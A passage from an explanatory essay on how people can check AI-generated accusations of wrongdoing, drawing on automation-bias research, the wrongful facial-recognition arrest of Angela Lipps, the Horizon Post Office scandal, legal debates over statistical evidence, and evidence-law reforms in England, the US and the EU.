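The overseer can ask a second system the original question instead of asking it for a defence, and give it the same records but not the accusation, the suspect's name or the accuser's notes. This protects it from suggestions like the false expert opinion that swayed AI judges in Brown and colleagues' tests. A defender, by contrast, has to read the accusation, so it may accept the accuser's framing even while arguing against it.

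If both systems pick the same person out of a bank's 2,000,000 customers, the accuser probably did not invent its evidence. But an innocent customer whose records happen to fit the fraud will look guilty to both. The overseer should ask the second system to list every customer whose records fit, not just the most likely suspect. If it lists 21 people, the accusation against any one of them is weak, even if both systems rank the same person first.

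Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the second system may have found the real culprit or just missed the decisive record. Unlike a defender, the second system also gives no reason to doubt a particular step. But a long discussion between models is not always more useful than separate answers. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that debate did no better than a majority vote on reasoning tasks when both used the same number of answers.

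A defender can cost far less than a fresh investigation. Suppose searching ten million records costs £4,000 in computing. A fresh investigation would cost about another £4,000, while a defender that starts from the accusation and reads 5,000 related records would cost about £2. However, a thorough search for other suspects could cost as much as a fresh investigation.

A written defence is therefore the better first step for an accusation that rests on a few records, and it may be enough before asking an officer to explain some shift entries. A fresh investigation is more useful when the accuser chose one suspect from a large population, when investigators had already told it whom they suspected, or when its argument is too long for a defender to find the flaw. If someone could lose a job or go to prison, £4,000 is a small price for both. The overseer can run the fresh investigation first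 and then have the two systems debate only the points where their findings differ.

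## Using human reviewers where they can help

A person usually judges the debate between two AI systems, and a person checks the decisive items. People in both jobs err by accepting false accusations because a machine produced them, and by rejecting true ones because they trust their own judgement too much.

In the invented police force, the accuser names 50 guilty officers and 99 innocent ones. What a review achieves depends on which of those accusations the reviewer rejects:

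| What the reviewer does | Guilty officers still accused | Innocent officers still accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 49 | 94 | 34% |
| Rejects 40% of accusations at random | 30 | 59 | 34% |
| Rejects 10% of the true accusations and 80% of the false ones | 45 | 20 | 69% |

If the reviewer cannot tell true accusations from false ones, rejecting many of them lets 20 guilty officers go free and leaves the remaining accusations no more reliable than before, even though it can look like careful work.

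### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos from the internet. It suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* reports that West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo police but did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

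A Fargo detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Prosecutors charged her, a judge signed a warrant on 1 July, and officers arrested her on 14 July. She spent 163 days in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that, according to her lawsuit, she was held in Tennessee partly for alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. Fargo police first interviewed her on 19 December, after her lawyer had found bank records showing that she was in Tennessee during the crimes. She left jail on 24 December.

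*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) quotes the police chief, Dave Zibolski, defending the process on the grounds that a prosecutor and a judge had reviewed the case. But a second and third reviewer add little if they read the same file and nobody looks for new evidence. The detective's comparison was also weak evidence, because the software had picked Lipps from billions of photos for her resemblance to the photo on the ID, and anyone it suggested would have looked similar. Even a correct match would have shown only whose photo was on the card, and somebody else could have been carrying it.

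Zibolski said that investigators had also taken steps independent of AI, though it is unclear what other evidence linked Lipps to the crimes. Several officials could have made a simple check:

| Official | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Detective, before sending the case to prosecutors on 2 June | Compare Lipps with the surveillance footage, and find out where she was on the days of the fraud |
| Prosecutor, before charging her on 1 July | Ask what placed her in North Dakota, apart from her appearance |
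| Judge, before signing the warrant | Ask how the police had come to suspect her |
| Jail and prosecution staff, from 30 October | Tell the detective that she was in the Fargo jail and available for an interview |

The footage might have settled early whether Angela Lipps was the woman in it, since the lawsuit says that woman had a different build, facial features and tattoos. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) reports that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed someone had sent the surveillance photos to the state's trained facial recognition staff. Zibolski says his department did not learn that Lipps was in custody until 5 December, but her lawyers say they have seen an email that told North Dakota law enforcement staff about the arrest on the day it happened.

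Lipps is seeking $10 million. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A judge can question a facial recognition match only if the police disclose it. In a similar case, a Ms Williams spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had posted the suspect's picture to a mailing list, and someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and sent back her name, according to the ACLU of Maryland. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* adds that the police concealed the match from the court when they applied for a warrant. (The ACLU, a civil liberties group, was acting on her behalf.)

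Fargo police now involve a unit commander before detectives use facial recognition, and allow only state or federal bodies to run the searches, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Zibolski thought a commander might have told the detectives to try other steps first. That would have helped Lipps, but a commander who only reread the file would probably have approved it too.

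### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to automated systems and check less for themselves. It can lead people to follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged three times as many matches correct as actually were.

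Telling people to be careful does not solve this. Green reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Explanations can make it worse, because people may trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with reasons.

### Rejecting a confident accusation

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each read ten short accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. Half the accounts contained lies. For each account, participants saw an AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), then gave their own on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others.

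When the AI called an account a lie, participants' verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it called an account true, they were only 5 points closer to "lie". The gap widened as the AI became more confident that someone was lying.

Loconte and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots a test's detection rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true account, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Suppose a judge gives three lies suspicion scores of 90, 70 and 40, and three true accounts scores of 60, 30 and 20. The lie has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

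The more accurate AI had an AUC of 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76, so they would have done better by copying it. With the less accurate AI, which had an AUC of 0.54, people reached 0.57, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Part of the finding about confidence may be arithmetic. Someone who ignores the AI and always answers 0 is 45 points from a verdict of −45, but only 5 from a verdict of −5. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 does not have this problem. But the AI was fictitious, nobody faced consequences for a wrong answer, and the researchers excluded about a quarter of the original 493 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. When they included these people, one of the main results, that the effect of confidence depended on both the AI's accuracy and its verdict, was no longer significant.

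The task also suited the AI, because people are hardly better than chance at spotting lies from someone's words, and police officers are not much better than anyone else. Participants who thought they were better than the AI tended to depart further from its verdicts.

Overseers may also be more at risk of believing an AI's accusations too readily if they chose to consult it. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which some people could choose whether to see a lie detector's verdict, while others saw it automatically. Those who chose to see the verdict were more likely to follow the detector's accusations.

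### Green's criticism of human oversight

Many governments require a person to oversee decisions made with algorithms. Green examined 41 of these policies, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials can overrule the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

All three approaches assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green argues that most evidence contradicts this. For instance, American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm would release.

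He also argues that these policies can do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Requiring human review let the department keep using the software and blame the detectives when it failed. Vagle makes a similar argument in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* about the Lipps case, where the software's maker said that police must corroborate its results independently.

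However, some evidence suggests that human reviewers can help. Green mentions a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The staff could also use information from callers that the algorithm did not take into account. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the county's staff had also reduced a racial gap in investigations. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children, and the staff's decisions reduced the difference to 9 points.

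A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to improve performance on tasks where people were better than the AI, and to lower it where the AI was better.

In much of the research Green cites, people tried to improve on an algorithm's prediction using the same facts the algorithm had. An overseer can instead look for a new fact. For example, Lipps's lawyer found her bank records without needing to know how facial recognition works.

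Green would still not assume from this that human review works. He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human review is effective, and then get public approval. An overseer can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by testing the reviewers as well as the AI.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Reviewers can become less careful as an AI's accusations become more accurate, because they seldom find anything wrong and learn to stop looking sooner. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

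Suppose reviewers of accusations behaved the same way. If 100 of 1,000 accusations were false, the reviewers would miss 16. If the accuser improved and only 10 were false, they would miss 3. Fewer innocent people would remain accused, but the reviewers would catch a smaller share of the false accusations.

Looking for tools in pictures is much simpler than reviewing an accusation, and researchers disagree about the cause of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many were hasty responses. Later work by Wolfe's group found that people still missed some kinds of rare target. Letting reviewers reopen a decision is easy, so it is worth doing whatever the cause of the misses.

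### More accusations than reviewers can check

Reviewers also need enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the time each one takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total available time.

Suppose ten reviewers each have 1,600 hours a year, and a proper review of one accusation takes eight hours. Together they can review 2,000 accusations a year. If the AI produces 1,000 accusations in the first year and 30% more each year after that, the number will exceed the reviewers' capacity after about 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only another 2.6 years, when there will be 4,000 accusations a year. If that number doubled again without new staff, reviewers would have four hours for each accusation.

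Cutting the workload once has the same weakness and helps much less than slowing its growth. Naito calculates that if the workload grows 30% a year, even a permanent 95% cut would delay the problem by only 11.4 years.

Less time seems to make reviews worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after they are promoted. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

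Naito's model is theoretical and does not use measurements of reviewers' capacity. It also concerns places where anyone can submit material, such as courts and patent offices. A police complaints office that receives AI-written accusations from the public is one such place. But a police force that runs its own AI accuser can release only as many accusations as its staff can review, much as HMRC limited itself to 50 new enquiries a week when it restarted its child benefit checks.

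Naito proposes that places that cannot control what arrives score each submission by features software can count, such as length and number of references, and limit the total admitted for review. This avoids having an AI choose which submissions deserve attention, since its errors would affect the choice. But urgent or well-founded complaints may have to wait.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

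Reviewers are less likely to copy an AI's answer if they have already written down their own. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision before showing them an algorithm's suggestion improved the results. For an accusation, the reviewer could read the decisive items of evidence without seeing the accuser's conclusion, write down how likely guilt seems, and name a record that would change that estimate. The overseer can mix in files about stand-ins so that the reviewer does not know whom the AI accused.

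This method may encourage the opposite mistake, because people can become attached to their first answer. So when the reviewer and the AI disagree, the reviewer should have to identify and check the record that explains the disagreement.

#### Revealing the evidence in stages

In 2004 the FBI searched a database for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings. An examiner matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear fingerprint, seeing some of its details in the blurred one from the bag.

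Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, is a way to prevent this. An examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner can make only limited changes afterwards and must record them. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the idea to other kinds of expert judgement, so that experts see the most relevant and objective information first and the most suggestive last.

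In the Lipps case, the detective could have written a description of the woman in the surveillance footage, including her build and tattoos, before opening the photo that the software had found. A reviewer of roster abuse could work in this order:

1. Read the shift entries, without names, and write down what is odd about them.
2. Read the staffing records for that team and the entries of comparable officers.
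3. Read the accuser's reasoning.
4. Read any complaints or suspicions about the officer.

The reviewer writes a probability of guilt after each stage and cannot delete earlier estimates. If the probability jumps at stage 4, the overseer can see that suspicion influenced the reviewer more than the roster did.

There is good evidence that context can influence experts. Two analysts who knew the background of a rape case had concluded that a suspect could be one of the sources of the DNA evidence. Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same evidence to 17 other analysts without the background. Only one agreed, 12 excluded the suspect, and four found the evidence inconclusive. Differences between laboratories might explain some of the disagreement, and the study did not test the full staged procedure.

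#### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Two more FBI examiners confirmed the match to Mayfield, but both knew what their colleague had concluded. A second opinion is more useful when the reviewer doesn't know the first reviewer's conclusion. In the FBI fingerprint study in which examiners declared a false match about once in 600 comparisons, a second examiner working independently would have caught every false match and most of the missed matches.

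Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of false accusations. If they work separately and their errors are independent, only 9% of false accusations will get past both. If the second reviewer always copies the first, 30% will. The real figure will usually lie in between, because a false record in the file can mislead both reviewers.

#### Planting errors to measure vigilance

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. An overseer can similarly give reviewers accusations with a known flaw, such as a wrong date or a record about someone else. This tests the reviewers, whereas the solved cases described earlier test the AI.

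If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. The overseer should also plant sound accusations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets after short periods with many targets and feedback on every answer.

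#### Authority and time to say no

A reviewer who finds a problem must be able to stop the accusation. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval before staff can overrule an algorithm. Green thinks researchers should evaluate this rule. Its obvious weakness is that agreeing with the algorithm takes less work than overruling it. The overseer can remove that incentive by requiring a written reason for every decision and never setting a daily quota that leaves too little time for a proper check. A reviewer who must finish 20 accusations in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each.

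### What people can do in a few hours

A reviewer can check a decisive item against its original, talk to the accused and look for a record that the accuser never had.

The interviewer should ask the accused for something that others can check, rather than try to judge whether the accused sounds honest, since people are very bad at that. If an officer says that a supervisor changed the shift, the reviewer can ask the supervisor and look at the roster system's log. Before revealing the details of the accusation, the interviewer should ask where the accused was and what happened. The interviewer should then give the accused a chance to answer each decisive item.

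A record from outside the accuser's data can greatly change the result. Suppose the file had made it 50% likely that Lipps was the woman at the bank. The chance of finding a payment made with her card in Tennessee at the time of the fraud might be 60% if she was innocent and 2% if she was guilty, since someone else could have used the card. Finding such a payment would divide the odds of guilt by 30, lowering the probability from 50% to about 3%. The Fargo police did not contact Lipps before her arrest, so they did not ask her for such a record.

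In the invented police force, a one-hour interview and two hours of checking for each of the 149 accused officers would take 447 hours, or about 11 weeks for one person.

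## Deciding what may be done on the strength of the accusation

After these checks, an overseer is usually still unsure whether the accused is guilty, and must decide what to do. The right decision depends on how much harm it would do to act against the accused if they are innocent, and how much it would do to not act if they are guilty.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability of guilt, *F* the cost of acting against an innocent person and *M* the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

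(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If dismissing an innocent officer is ten times as bad as keeping a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91.

The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. People often quote him to support treating a wrongful punishment as ten times as bad as a wrongful escape. Weighting the errors this way does not mean that ten guilty people will escape for every innocent person punished. If a force dismisses 1,000 officers who are each 95% likely to be guilty, about 50 of them will be innocent, and none of the guilty ones in the group will escape. An overseer who finds 50 too many needs a higher threshold for dismissal.

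No formula can measure the harm of acting on a false accusation or of failing to act on a true one. The accused bears the first harm and the public bears most of the second, so the overseer should write down the ratio between them before seeing any names. Someone who already dislikes the accused can easily choose a ratio that would justify dismissing them.

### A ladder of actions

Each action has its own costs, so each has its own threshold. The ratios here are invented, and another overseer could reasonably choose others:

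| Action | Cost of a false accusation : cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another record | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Ask the accused for an explanation | 1 : 5 | 17% |
| Suspend on full pay | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Name the accused in public | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Dismiss | 20 : 1 | 95% |
| Imprison | 100 : 1 | 99% |

In the invented police force, an officer with the roster pattern is 34% likely to be guilty. By these ratios, the force may ask the officer for an explanation but may not suspend them. If the officer is a supervisor, the estimate is 34% or 68%, depending on the population used. The threshold for suspension lies between the two, so the force should find out more before it suspends a supervisor.

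The harm from not suspending a guilty officer depends on what else the overseer can do. If the force takes away the officer's permission to edit rosters, a guilty officer can do little further damage. Suppose this cuts the harm from not suspending a guilty officer to a fifth of what it was. The probability of guilt needed to justify suspension then rises from 50% to 83%.

An action can also do more harm than its name suggests. Suspension on full pay is unpleasant, but suspending child benefit, as HMRC did before hearing from the families, takes away money that a family may need that week. Publicly naming an accused police officer is worse than it looks because the force cannot make people forget the headlines, even if it later reinstates the officer.

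Even above the threshold, it may be better to check again. Suppose an officer is 93% likely to be guilty, and dismissing an innocent officer is ten times as harmful as keeping a guilty one. If keeping a guilty officer counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.07 × 10 = 0.70 for dismissal and 0.93 for keeping the officer, so dismissal is the better choice under the formula. But if a staffing record would clear 80% of innocent officers and no guilty ones, checking it first reduces the expected harm to 0.14. The force should check the record unless doing so would cause more than half as much harm as keeping a guilty officer, which is hard to imagine.

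### When a high probability may not be enough

The formula gives the same result for every 95% probability, whatever evidence it came from. Many lawyers and philosophers think this is wrong because of a group of cases known as the proof paradox.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organiser sues one spectator, who is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false, yet it seems unjust to make the spectator pay. On the same evidence, the organiser could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. Even if 990 of them had climbed the fence, the case against a random spectator would still seem to lack something.

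The other standard example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A bus forced Betty Smith's car into a parked one at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. Massachusetts's highest court held that this was not enough to make the company liable. In the version that law teachers use, a blue bus causes the accident, and the company owns 80% of the blue buses in town. Most people would not hold it liable on that figure alone, though they might if a witness who is right 80% of the time said the bus was the company's. The psychologist Gary Wells found this pattern in experiments in 1992, even though people thought the bus was about equally likely to be the company's in both cases.

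AI accusations can raise the same problem. Three records made it 99.5% probable that the procurement officer accused of selling a rival's bid was guilty. Having 2,160 of 4,000 weak signals, each found in 54% of corrupt officers and 50% of honest ones, made guilt 99.7% probable. If only the probability matters, the weak signals are stronger evidence than the three records.

#### Thomson on causes

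Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against a person must have an appropriate causal connection with what the person did. If the company's bus hit the car, that helps explain why the witness reported one of its buses, but the company would have 80% of the town's buses whoever caused the accident.

For the 4,000 signals, this means finding out what produced each one. Selling a bid could cause a late login the night before a deadline, but not the officer's ten-year habit of writing short emails. Perhaps most officers who take bribes are in debt and work long hours, and the signals only pick out people like that. Dates can help, because a trace of the sale cannot appear before anyone planned the sale.

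However, evidence can be causally connected to a crime and still be weak. A single late login, for example, may be a real trace of the crime but prove almost nothing.

#### Enoch, Spectre and Fisher on sensitivity

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. A good witness's testimony is sensitive, because the witness would probably not have named the company if another company's bus had hit the car. The attendance figures from the rodeo with 990 gatecrashers are not sensitive, because if the accused spectator had paid, 98.9% of the crowd would still have been gatecrashers and the organiser would have had the same case.

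The weak signals may or may not pass. The figures of 54% and 50% compare different people, so they do not show how many signals this officer would have had if honest. That number might be about 2,000, or it might still be 2,160. An overseer can check the officer's records from a year when the contractor was not bidding. If the count was just as high then, the evidence is probably not sensitive.

Enoch and his co-authors think sensitivity matters in law mainly because of incentives. A spectator who knows that the court will rely on the headcount gains nothing by paying, since the court will treat those who pay and those who don't alike. Similarly, if an accuser picks out officers in debt, an officer in debt has as much reason to fear it after refusing a bribe as after taking one. This matters for a council that runs the same search every month.

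The test can give odd results. Suppose an excellent witness names the company, but a liar would have named it if the witness had not. The court would have heard testimony against the company either way, even though the witness it heard was reliable.

#### Smith on what needs explaining

In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), Martin Smith argues that evidence must give what he calls normic support, meaning that, given the evidence, the accused's innocence would need more explanation than guilt would. If a witness with a clear view is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as a lie or bad light. No such explanation is needed if a random spectator turns out to be one of the ten who paid, because ten people did pay.

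The three records pass this test. If the officer is innocent, something must explain the £8,000 from the contractor, the login and the message about the price. The weak signals probably fail it. If they are independent, only about one honest officer in 4.4 million would show 2,160 or more, but in Smith's view some improbable events, such as a particular person winning the lottery, need no explanation.

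Smith's account seems too strict in some cases. A coincidental DNA match needs no special explanation either, so the account appears to rule out convictions that rest on DNA alone, however small the chance of a coincidence.

#### The defence of probability

Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend the opposing view in *Legal Probabilism: A Qualified Defence* (2019). They think a standard of proof is best understood as a threshold of probability. Comparing error rates supports their view. If a court decides 1,000 cases against the accused on statistics that are right 99% of the time, it wrongs about 10 people, compared with about 200 if it relies on witnesses who are right 80% of the time. A court that accepts only witnesses has to explain why their evidence is better even though relying on it wrongs about 190 more people.

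People who hold this view can also explain some of the unease about the rodeo. An organiser would normally have a ticket stub or a steward who saw something, so when the organiser offers only a headcount, people suspect that the rest of the evidence didn't help the case.

On this view, the council could dismiss the procurement officer if the 99.7% probability of guilt were reliable, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that honest officers show each signal 50% of the time. If honest officers in this job show each signal 52% of the time, the probability of guilt is only 2.4%, as calculated earlier. If the overseer is 90% sure of the 50% rate and gives the 52% rate the other 10%, the probability of guilt drops from 99.7% to about 20%. It falls so far because an honest officer is much more likely to reach 2,160 signals under the 52% rate, so the count is evidence for that rate.

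In practice, then, even someone who cares only about probability should rarely punish anyone on weak signals. The signals can justify looking for a payment, and if investigators find one, the case can meet the standards of all four accounts. The accounts conflict only when the rates are well established and there is no direct trace to find. In that situation, the council could move the officer to a job without access to sealed bids, which protects the public without declaring the officer guilty. Dismissal would be much harder to defend, mainly because of the argument about incentives.

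### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office case shows what can happen when courts assume a computer's records are correct. From 1999, the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed that branches had less money than they should, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmasters who ran them, and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. But Horizon had faults that could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing.

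Reportedly more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), though other accounts say that many were prosecuted. In the previous 11 years, 90 were convicted. On Mayer Brown's figure, the rate rose from about 8 a year to more than 50. This sudden jump in apparent dishonesty was a reason to test the Horizon software, even though the Post Office could suppose that Horizon was catching thieves whom the old accounts had missed.

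If Horizon created a false shortfall in only 1% of honest branches, the branches with false shortfalls could still outnumber the ones with real thefts, because few sub-postmasters steal. Anyone who assumes the software is always right will think every sub-postmaster with a shortfall is guilty.

English law encouraged that assumption. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly and that any faults had not affected its output, according to a speaker in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

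In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) argues that the Law Commission wrongly generalised from breath-testing devices when it recommended the repeal. He thinks the presumption should cover only types of instrument that courts already accept as generally trustworthy. A breath tester does one thing, and its maker can test it against samples of known strength, whereas Horizon handled the accounts of thousands of branches.

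A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but it was the Post Office and Fujitsu that had the error logs and knew about earlier faults. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* uses Seema Misra's case to show why this was so difficult. She went to prison in 2010, while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal did not quash her conviction until 2021. An Act of 24 May 2024 quashed most of the remaining convictions.

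#### Reform in England

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) replied that the burden of proof should shift and that the errors of probabilistic tools should count as evidence in the accused's favour.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption. Under the amendment, computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Hansard, Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in force.

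Court rules alone may not be enough. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) recorded the committee's view that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also part of the common law. Rules could still require earlier notice, more disclosure and a proper chance to challenge the software.

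Ministers have worried about burdening every case that involves a computer, which is now nearly every case. Lord Arbuthnot replied that criminal trials still go ahead in France and Germany, both of which the minister's own letter used as comparisons, even though France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered and Germany requires some systems to pass formal tests.

Lord Beamish told the same debate that the first appeal about Capture, an older system that ran on floppy disks, was going to the Court of Appeal. According to Hansard, the Post Office was opposing the appeal, and the convicted person had died, leaving an elderly husband to wait for the result.

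### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert evidence to come from reliable methods. It covers an expert who uses AI, but it may not cover a witness who presents an AI's output without understanding how the system works. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, an example the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives in an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

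Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After public comment, it decided in May 2026 not to go ahead for now (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). It rewrote the draft and planned to consult experts in the autumn.

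The rule is therefore not in force, and may never be. As of May, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project.

The new draft is still a useful checklist. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require reasonable notice to the other side. The committee's note also suggests that judges consider:

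- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case;
- which records it keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output;
- whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to it.

Cybercheck, whose makers did not disclose its code, would have had trouble with all three. According to the note, judges should usually exclude evidence from a system if nobody can explain how it reached its result, but good validation studies could overcome that objection. Accusations from a system that performs very well on solved cases might therefore be admitted.

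Bellin would instead extend the rule against hearsay to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee thinks it probably does not fit, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin replies that the hearsay rules already contain well-developed exceptions for deciding which statements are trustworthy enough to admit.

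Either change would mainly affect trials. Angela Lipps spent 163 days in jail because of a facial recognition match that no jury heard about. Many people accused by an AI will face an employer or a benefits office rather than a court.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more of these settings, classing many systems used in policing, employment and public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National law can exempt the police from this two-person check.

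The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

Since February 2025, the EU has banned using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The ban covers only predictions, so it does not settle whether an accuser may use traits as evidence of a past crime. But it distinguishes, much as Thomson does, between facts connected with a crime and facts about the kind of person who commits one.

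### Disclosure and appeal

Accused people can often explain one suspicious record, but to contest a search they need to know how the accuser carried it out. In the Lords debate on Horizon, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer fault could prove it without access to the system.

Existing disclosure rules address part of the problem. English prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to hand over important evidence that favours the accused. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the facial recognition system used to identify him, including its error rates.

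These duties work less well for facts that nobody recognizes as evidence. When an AI makes the accusation, the accused should get the evidence trail, the number of people the AI searched through and a list of the others who fitted the evidence. They should also be told about errors the system has made in other cases, which is what sub-postmasters needed most. An independent expert should be able to rerun the AI on altered evidence, because otherwise only the accusing side can do the tests with stand-ins and wrong dates.

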